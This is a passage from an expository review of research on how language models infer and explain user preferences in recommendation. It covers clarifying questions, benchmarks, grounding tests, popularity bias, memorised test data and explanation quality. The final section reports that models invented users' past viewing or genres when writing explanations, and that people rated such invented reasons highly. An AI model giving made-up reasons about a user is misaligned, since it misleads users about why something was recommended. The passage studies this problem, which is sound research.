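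To compare questions, the method calculates the uncertainty each would leave on average. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which for *n* equally likely products is log₂ *n* bits. Six cases start at log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. "Is it green?" leaves 1 bit after a yes and 2 bits after a no, and the average is

$$\tfrac{2}{6}\times 1 + \tfrac{4}{6}\times 2 \approx 1.67 \text{ bits}$$

Asking "Is it plastic?" leaves log₂ 5 bits of uncertainty five times out of six and none otherwise, an average of about 1.93 bits, so the question about colour is better. GPT-4 by itself asked about plastic first and needed five questions to find the purple case, although three are always enough.

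The method had GPT-4 propose several questions and picked the one with the lowest expected entropy. In 150 tasks with ten products each, it found the right product more often after three questions than either of two other methods did after four. One of those methods simply had GPT-4 ask questions. The other, ReAct, had it write out its thoughts about what to ask before each question.

The calculation assumes that answers are always reliable, so one mistaken "no" permanently rules out the right product. Using probabilities less extreme than 0 and 1 avoids this. Suppose the chatbot considers it equally likely that Maya likes brevity or plain language, and asks her to choose between a long plain explanation and a short technical one. If people who like brevity pick the short one 80% of the time, and people who like plain language pick it 10% of the time, choosing it raises the probability that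 she likes brevity from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The chatbot still assigns an 11% probability to her liking plain language, in case she misread the question.

Models are often poor at asking about preferences that don't come from a short list. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, from competition mathematics to everyday social situations. Simulated users differed in how they wanted the solution explained, such as with more sympathy or less jargon. Each model answered without any information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with a full list of the user's preferences. The researchers scored how well each answer suited the user, and calculated

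$$100 \times \frac{S_{\text{asked}} - S_{\text{generic}}}{S_{\text{told}} - S_{\text{generic}}}$$

If generic answers score 3.0 out of 5 and answers with the full list score 4.0, a score of 3.2 after asking gives 20 on this scale, and 2.8 gives −20.

The result was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), meaning a generic answer would have served the user better. No model scored much above 40 on any set. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to do better, but forcing models to ask more made their answers to mathematics and science problems suit the users less.

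Tailoring the answers also made them less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems without information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking. Accuracy fell even when models were given the full list and didn't have to ask, so the extra conversation wasn't the only cause. The scores for how well answers suited users are less certain, because human annotators agreed only moderately about which preferences mattered for a given problem.

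*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates between 32% and 98% on tasks that include answering questions, summarising texts and the game of 20 Questions. When users had three hidden preferences, the models succeeded in about 90% of conversations about medical care but only 20% to 50% of those about shopping. These rates are higher than PrefDisco's scores would suggest, partly because the test is more forgiving. In the answering and summarising tasks, the model writes a new response after each of up to ten questions, and the conversation counts as a success as soon as one response satisfies every preference.

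One of their examples shows why the order of questions matters. A user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then price and style, then dietary restrictions, and learned that the user avoids spicy food on its third question. A small Qwen model followed up on the first answer with questions about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and didn't learn this until its fifth question.

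The task was much easier when users volunteered comments on a draft. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries, for example, rose from 64% to 100%. The most common errors came after the model had found a preference. It dropped or contradicted the preference later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in the answer. These errors fit the gap between knowing and acting that Feng and colleagues measured.

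### When the evidence does not settle the answer

A chatbot can't always ask what a person prefers, and sometimes it should say that the evidence doesn't determine the answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models recognise such cases. The models answered questions about explicit rankings, so the study concerns reasoning about given preferences rather than inferring new ones from behaviour. The advantage of this design is that logic determines which questions have an answer.

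If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it follows that they prefer tea to juice. If the record shows only that they prefer tea to both coffee and juice, their preference between coffee and juice is unknown. The models did much worse on questions of the second kind, and in several settings almost never gave "unknown" as the answer.

When a ranking didn't settle a question, the models often relied on an assumption. Suppose someone ranks four books A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The ranking doesn't reveal whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C together, because A ranks above B but D ranks below C. In nearly all such cases, the models chose the set with the single best item, even when that set had only one item and the other had twenty. Few answers mentioned that this was an assumption. Giving credit to those that did hardly changed the gap between the two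 kinds of question.

The models made different kinds of errors. When a list of comparisons was too incomplete to determine an answer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to give one anyway. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B more often answered that the comparisons didn't settle the question when a longer chain of them did. A model that often answers "I can't tell" may therefore just be stopping its reasoning too early.

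Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped on some tasks. On the incomplete lists, it made Gemini better at spotting unanswerable questions but led Claude to choose that option even when there was an answer. Letting the models write and run code removed the mistakes they had made on long rankings. They still got every unanswerable comparison between sets wrong, because they wrote the same assumption into the program.

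This problem is harder for a model that infers preferences from behaviour, because it has to work out the ranking as well as what follows from it. In Maya's case, it would have to identify brevity and plain language as two possible explanations for her choice before it could conclude that the evidence doesn't favour either one. Hosseini and colleagues did not test whether models can identify competing explanations in this way.

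## Testing whether an inferred preference rests on evidence and affects the result

A model may state a preference that sounds right but has little to do with the user's history, or that makes no difference to what it recommends. To test whether a preference rests on evidence, researchers can hide the evidence cited for it and check whether the model becomes less likely to state it. To test whether the preference affects the result, they can delete it and check whether the ranking of items changes. They can also compare the same model's predictions with and without the stated preferences to see whether these improve the predictions.

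A false preference can pass all of these tests. Suppose the model in the earlier film example stops stating that Maya likes animated musicals when researchers hide *Frozen*, and ranks *Moana* lower when they delete the statement. The statement may also improve predictions for her account, because of her niece's visits. It then rests on evidence and affects the result, but it is still wrong about Maya. The tests show how the model uses her viewing history, which doesn't include why she watched anything.

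A true preference can also fail the deletion test. If Maya's description mentions both "space films" and "films about astronauts", deleting either one may leave the ranking unchanged because the other carries the same information.

### Claims tied to evidence

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, built the grounding and influence tests into the training of a recommender called PROVE-REC, published in October. Their main example is a shopper with three past purchases:

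- **E1:** headphones, five stars, "Very comfortable for long listening"
- **E2:** earbuds, two stars, "The battery dies too quickly"
- **E3:** a headset, five stars, with a review that praises the microphone

The shopper's next purchase is a comfortable over-ear headset with a long battery life. The system handles this case in four steps:

1. In the first pass, the model receives the whole history and writes a short list of claims. Each claim names something the shopper prefers or avoids and cites the entries behind it. Here the claims are that the shopper prefers comfort (E1) and avoids short battery life (E2).
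2. In the second pass, the same model receives only these claims and the entries they cite, and predicts the next item. It no longer has E3, so it can't write a list of claims and then predict from the full history anyway.
3. To check grounding, the researchers blank out E1 and measure how probable the comfort claim is. They repeat this with E3 blanked out instead. E3 is the control, an uncited entry with a similar rating from about the same time.
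4. To check influence, they delete the comfort claim but leave E1 and E2 in the prompt. They then measure how much of its lead the correct headset loses over its closest rival in a sample of other items.

The control matters because blanking out any part of a prompt can disturb a model's output. If *g* is the average log-probability per token of the claim, and *M* is the correct item's lead, the two measures are

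$$\Delta_{\text{grounding}} = g_{\text{control hidden}} - g_{\text{cited entry hidden}} \qquad\quad \Delta_{\text{influence}} = M_{\text{with claim}} - M_{\text{without claim}}$$

and a check succeeds if the result is above zero. Suppose *g* is −1.2 with E3 hidden and −1.5 with E1 hidden. The grounding measure is 0.3, so the comfort claim depends more on the comfort review than on the microphone review. If the headset leads by 0.5 with the claim and by 0.6 without it, the influence measure is −0.1 and the claim fails that check.

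The table shows how often the checks succeeded on two Amazon categories and Yelp, with and without training on these measures. If the cited entry mattered no more than the control, the grounding check would succeed about half the time.

| Data | Grounding, without training | Grounding, with training | Influence, without training | Influence, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 51.9% | 76.8% | 53.2% | 82.1% |
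| Tools | 51.1% | 73.9% | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Yelp | 50.9% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 72.6% |

Without this training, the model cited evidence in the correct format, but its claims depended barely more on the cited entries than on the controls. Automatic checks had confirmed that each entry cited in its training examples existed, but not that the entry supported the claim. A citation in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model used the cited entry.

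The results with training are harder to interpret because training directly rewarded the quantities that the tests measure. When the researchers left out only the grounding reward, grounding success was just 54% to 56%. Hiding the cited entry also had a modest effect. On groceries, it made a typical token of the claim about 6% less probable, compared with about 1% for the control.

Part of that drop may be unrelated to the preference. The paper counts the labels of cited entries as part of a claim, so a model could learn not to write "E1" when E1 is blank, while "comfort" stays as probable as before. Scoring only the words that name the preference would rule this out.

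The influence test has a similar weakness. The training examples averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 claims per user, so deleting one would usually leave an empty list, and the ranking might change because the list is empty rather than because of what the claim said. Changing the layout of the claims without changing their meaning had a much smaller effect than deleting a claim (0.019 compared with 0.244 on groceries), but this doesn't show how an empty list affects the ranking. A stricter test would replace the claim with one from another shopper, or reverse it by changing "prefers comfort" to "avoids comfort". Hou and colleagues describe such a reversal but report results only for deletions.

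The training also penalises true but redundant claims. If the comfort review already leads the model to the right headset, the comfort claim may add nothing and count as a failure. The researchers accept that their two properties "do not define preference correctness".

They also prove an upper limit on the share of checks that fail. Each failure adds at least log 2 to the training penalty, so

$$P(\Delta \le 0) \le \frac{\text{average of } \log(1 + e^{-\Delta})}{\log 2}$$

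The theorem is correct but gives almost no practical assurance. On groceries, it guarantees that at most 96.8% of grounding checks fail, while the measured failure rate was 23.2%.

PROVE-REC also uses only a small part of each person's record. It receives at most 20 past items, with ratings and reviews for only the latest three, and it cuts each review to 64 characters. A review that began "Very comfortable for long listening, but I returned them because" would end there, and the model might infer that the shopper liked headphones they had returned.

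### Better predictions from the same data

To find out whether stated preferences improve predictions, Hou and colleagues compared several designs built on the same recommender. The table shows NDCG@10.

| Design | Groceries | Tools | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past items only | 0.0265 | 0.0143 | 0.0147 |
| Reviews, direct prediction | 0.0333 | 0.0192 | 0.0189 |
| Free-form rationale, then prediction | 0.0328 | 0.0196 | 0.0186 |
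| Claims with cited evidence | 0.0344 | 0.0209 | 0.0197 |
| The same, with verification training | 0.0356 | 0.0221 | 0.0211 |

Free-form rationales did slightly better than direct prediction from the reviews on the tools dataset and slightly worse on the other two. Most of the improvement over using past items alone came from adding the ratings and reviews, not from reasoning about them. Claims with cited evidence did better than free-form rationales on all three datasets, and verification training improved results a little more.

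The gain from adding unverified claims (0.0011) is small enough to question. The paper also lists a second direct version with ratings and reviews, which scored 0.0317 on groceries, 0.0016 below the 0.0333 in the table. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is larger than the gain from adding claims.

Unverified claims improved the scores even though they passed the grounding test at close to the chance rate, so better predictions don't show that a claim rests on its evidence. The scores may have improved because the first pass picks out two or three useful past items, which could help regardless of the claims' content. Giving the second pass those items without the claims, and measuring its accuracy across all users, would test this explanation.

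Writing the claims raised the time per prediction from about 65 to 313 milliseconds. A service could store the claims until the user's history changes, which would reduce the time to about 63 milliseconds.

### Popular items

A model can also predict choices well for reasons unrelated to the preferences it outputs. The simplest reason is that many people choose popular items. In Kang and McAuley's 2018 test, a ranking by popularity alone scored more than four-fifths as high as their trained model.

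Language models don't necessarily rely on popularity more than older systems do. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave four models the films a user had watched and asked for ten more. For each film *a*, they counted its ratings, *φ*(*a*), and compared the recommended films with the watched ones:

$$\text{popularity bias} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{recommended}} \log \varphi(a) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\text{watched}} \log \varphi(a)$$

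A score of zero means the recommendations were about as popular as the user's own films. With natural logarithms, GPT-4's score of 0.39 means its recommendations were typically about 1.5 times as popular.

| Method | Hit@10 | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.014 | 1.46 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.054 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.081 | 0.39 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar films | 0.282 | 0.96 |
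| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.411 | 0.63 |

Three of the four language models, including an earlier Claude not shown here, favoured popular films less than either kind of collaborative filtering did. Popularity alone can't explain GPT-4's hits, since always recommending the most popular films did far worse, but recommending popular films did help. When the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid mainstream films, its score fell to 0.005, partly because some niche suggestions weren't in the dataset and couldn't count as hits.

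How well popularity predicts users' choices varies greatly between tests. On MovieLens-1M, a smaller set of film ratings, *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hit@10 of 0.152 for recommending the most popular films and 0.225 for collaborative filtering based on similar users. Researchers can control for popularity by ranking the correct item against others that are equally popular. They can also give the model a different user's history. If its accuracy hardly changes, it isn't using much information about the person.

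In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) gave four models five products to choose from. One had been recommended in an online reply to a user's request, and the other four were popular alternatives. In all five subject areas, every model picked the recommended product more often when it was given the request and had to choose for that user than when it had to name the best product in general. This suggests that the models used the request.

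A rule that ignored the request and always picked the least popular product would have beaten every model in every area. The models didn't have the popularity figures and may not have followed this rule. Even so, it is possible to score high on the test without understanding the user. A check against a simple rule like this is easy to run on any benchmark.

### Memorised test data

MovieLens-1M has been public for years, so language models may have learned parts of it in pretraining. Di Palma and colleagues tested this by giving models examples of the file format and asking them to complete other entries. GPT-4o gave the right title for 80.76% of the 3,883 film IDs, the right profile for 16.52% of users, and the right next film for 9.37% of entries in users' histories.

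A model that has memorised users' histories could already have the test answers, whereas the film list contains no information about any particular user. The evidence that models memorised the histories is weaker than the evidence for the film list. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters completed 6.49% of the history entries, not far below GPT-4o, although it reproduced fewer than 2% of the titles. Some of these completions may be good guesses, and the paper doesn't report how often guessing would succeed. Di Palma and colleagues also found that recommendation accuracy was related to how much a model had memorised, but a more capable model may be better at both memorising and recommending.

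*Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) describes a follow-up with Llama models. One of its methods found strong but inconclusive signals of memorisation for the text about films, and none for the numbers that describe users and ratings.

A more direct approach is to expose a model to the test data on purpose. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared recommenders built on a clean 7-billion-parameter model with the same recommenders built on a contaminated copy. They had fine-tuned the copy on a tenth of the benchmark, including test cases, mixed with six times as much data from other services.

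The contamination improved results for 6 of the 14 combinations of method and dataset and harmed 8. A system called BinLLM improved by 6.0% on films but fell by 9.1% on books, where a method that had been well behind overtook it. In separate tests, data from the benchmark alone produced large but spurious gains, while unrelated data usually reduced accuracy. Leaked data can therefore change which method seems best, and it may be present even when a score isn't unusually high.

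This comparison shows how much leakage could matter, but not whether a commercial model has already learned a benchmark. To check this, researchers can test the model on choices people made after its training data ended, or on records that were never public. A large drop in accuracy from the public benchmark would suggest memorisation, if the new test is equally difficult.

Models can also memorise training data during fine-tuning, the subject of *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026). If many shoppers in the training data bought a certain case after a certain phone, a model can recommend the case to the next buyer of that phone without inferring any preference. The recommendation may be good, but if the model wrote that the buyer loves minimalist design, that would not explain it. A suitable control is to score separately the users whose last and next purchases never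 appeared in that order in the training data.

### Category shortcuts

The shopper in the headphone example had bought only audio products, so another audio product was a likely next purchase whether or not comfort mattered. Getting the category right can by itself greatly raise a model's score. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products, of which 50 are headphones, and the shopper's next purchase is a pair of headphones. Ten headphones picked at random would include the right pair 20% of the time, while ten products picked at random from the whole shop would include it 0.1% of the time.

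In He and colleagues' experiment with leaked rationales, the category name accounted for almost all of the benefit. The example Hou and colleagues chose to illustrate PROVE-REC has the same problem. The system inferred from noodle soup and miso ramen that the shopper likes "savory Asian soup products", and it ranked instant miso soup first. It also inferred that the shopper likes healthy food and easy preparation, but the product type alone might have been enough to produce that ranking.

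Researchers can test whether an inferred preference captures more than a product category by ranking the headphones a user chose against only other headphones. A liking for comfort should still improve the ranking, but "buys audio products" should not. Researchers can also compare the results with a baseline that recommends popular items from the user's most frequent category, to measure how much a written preference adds.

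### Right about the item, wrong about the user

An explanation can describe a product accurately and still give a reason that doesn't fit the customer. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who watches warm, light-hearted films and is recommended a prison drama about hope and redemption. The explanation praises the film's realistic portrayal of suffering. This is accurate, but the viewer has always avoided films about suffering and might have enjoyed this one for its theme of hope.

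Wang and Liu measured the share of features in an explanation that the item doesn't have, and the share that neither match nor closely resemble anything the user has praised in past reviews. If an explanation mentions four features, one of them false and two of them unlike anything the user has praised, its error rates are 25% and 50%.

G-Refer is a system that retrieves facts about items before it writes. Across books, films and Yelp businesses, only 10% to 19% of the features it mentioned were false, but 32% to 55% didn't match the user. Wang and Liu attribute such mismatches mainly to retrieval that favours generic, widely connected facts. Their system, PURE, selects facts that are specific and close to the user's history, which reduced the mismatches to between 12% and 17%.

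Good recommendations did not reliably indicate good explanations. LLMXRec ranked the right item in its top five more often than the other systems did, but about half of the features in its explanations didn't match the user.

PURE's advantage comes partly from choosing facts that resemble the user's history, which is the same resemblance the measure tests for. A user's real new interest could count as a mismatch. Graduate students who compared pairs of explanations mostly agreed with the measure, but they judged from summaries of users' past reviews. Their agreement shows that the measure captures consistency with the record, which may be incomplete or misleading in the same way as Maya's.

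When users state what they need, researchers can check a recommendation against what the users said. Hallak and colleagues distinguish between what follows from a request and what a model adds to it. If a user mentions harsh winters, it is reasonable for the model to ask about driving in snow, but not to treat all-wheel drive as a requirement.

Even stated needs are hard to check at scale. The team examined 3,129 answers to people who had specified a type of transmission or which wheels the engine should drive. It confirmed that 356 recommended cars met the requirement and 34 did not. It could not determine whether most of the rest did, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car.

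### What people and models rate highly

Invented reasons can be as appealing as real ones, so asking people whether an explanation seems good doesn't solve the problem. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) started with a film recommender whose reasons are known. It links a user to a new film through a path. For example, if the user has watched *Interstellar*, the path can lead from that film to *Dark Water* because both are dramas.

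A language model then wrote explanations from prompts that contained different information. Some prompts left out both the path and the user's history, so the model had no basis for explaining why the system had picked the film. It often invented past viewing or a favourite genre.

The researchers had 216 people and 14 language models rate the explanations from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as whether the explanation was satisfying or convincing. The table shows average ratings for the five kinds of prompt whose results people saw.

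| Information in the prompt, besides the film | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None; write for a layperson and be transparent | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Past films; write for a layperson and be transparent | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Past films; write for a layperson | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Past films | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest average rating to explanations that could not be truthful about the user or the system, and the lowest to the only ones based on the recommender's real reason. The top four average ratings differ only slightly, so the study doesn't show that people prefer invented reasons to ones that mention real past films. The truthful explanations were also much shorter, at about 28 words, and both people and models tended to rate longer explanations higher. A fairer comparison would use explanations of equal length.

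The participants were also judging recommendations for other people, so they had little chance of spotting an invented preference. Users who read about themselves, like the Instagram users who rated lists of their own interests in Meta's test, should be better at this. But they would recognise only false statements about their own tastes. Someone who loves dramas could not tell from a fluent paragraph whether that preference affected the recommendation.

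Language models are not a reliable substitute for human raters here. Wardatzky and colleagues found that every model changed its rating of the film recommendation when only the explanation changed. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the kind of explanation. A company that uses such ratings to choose its explanations could select the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.
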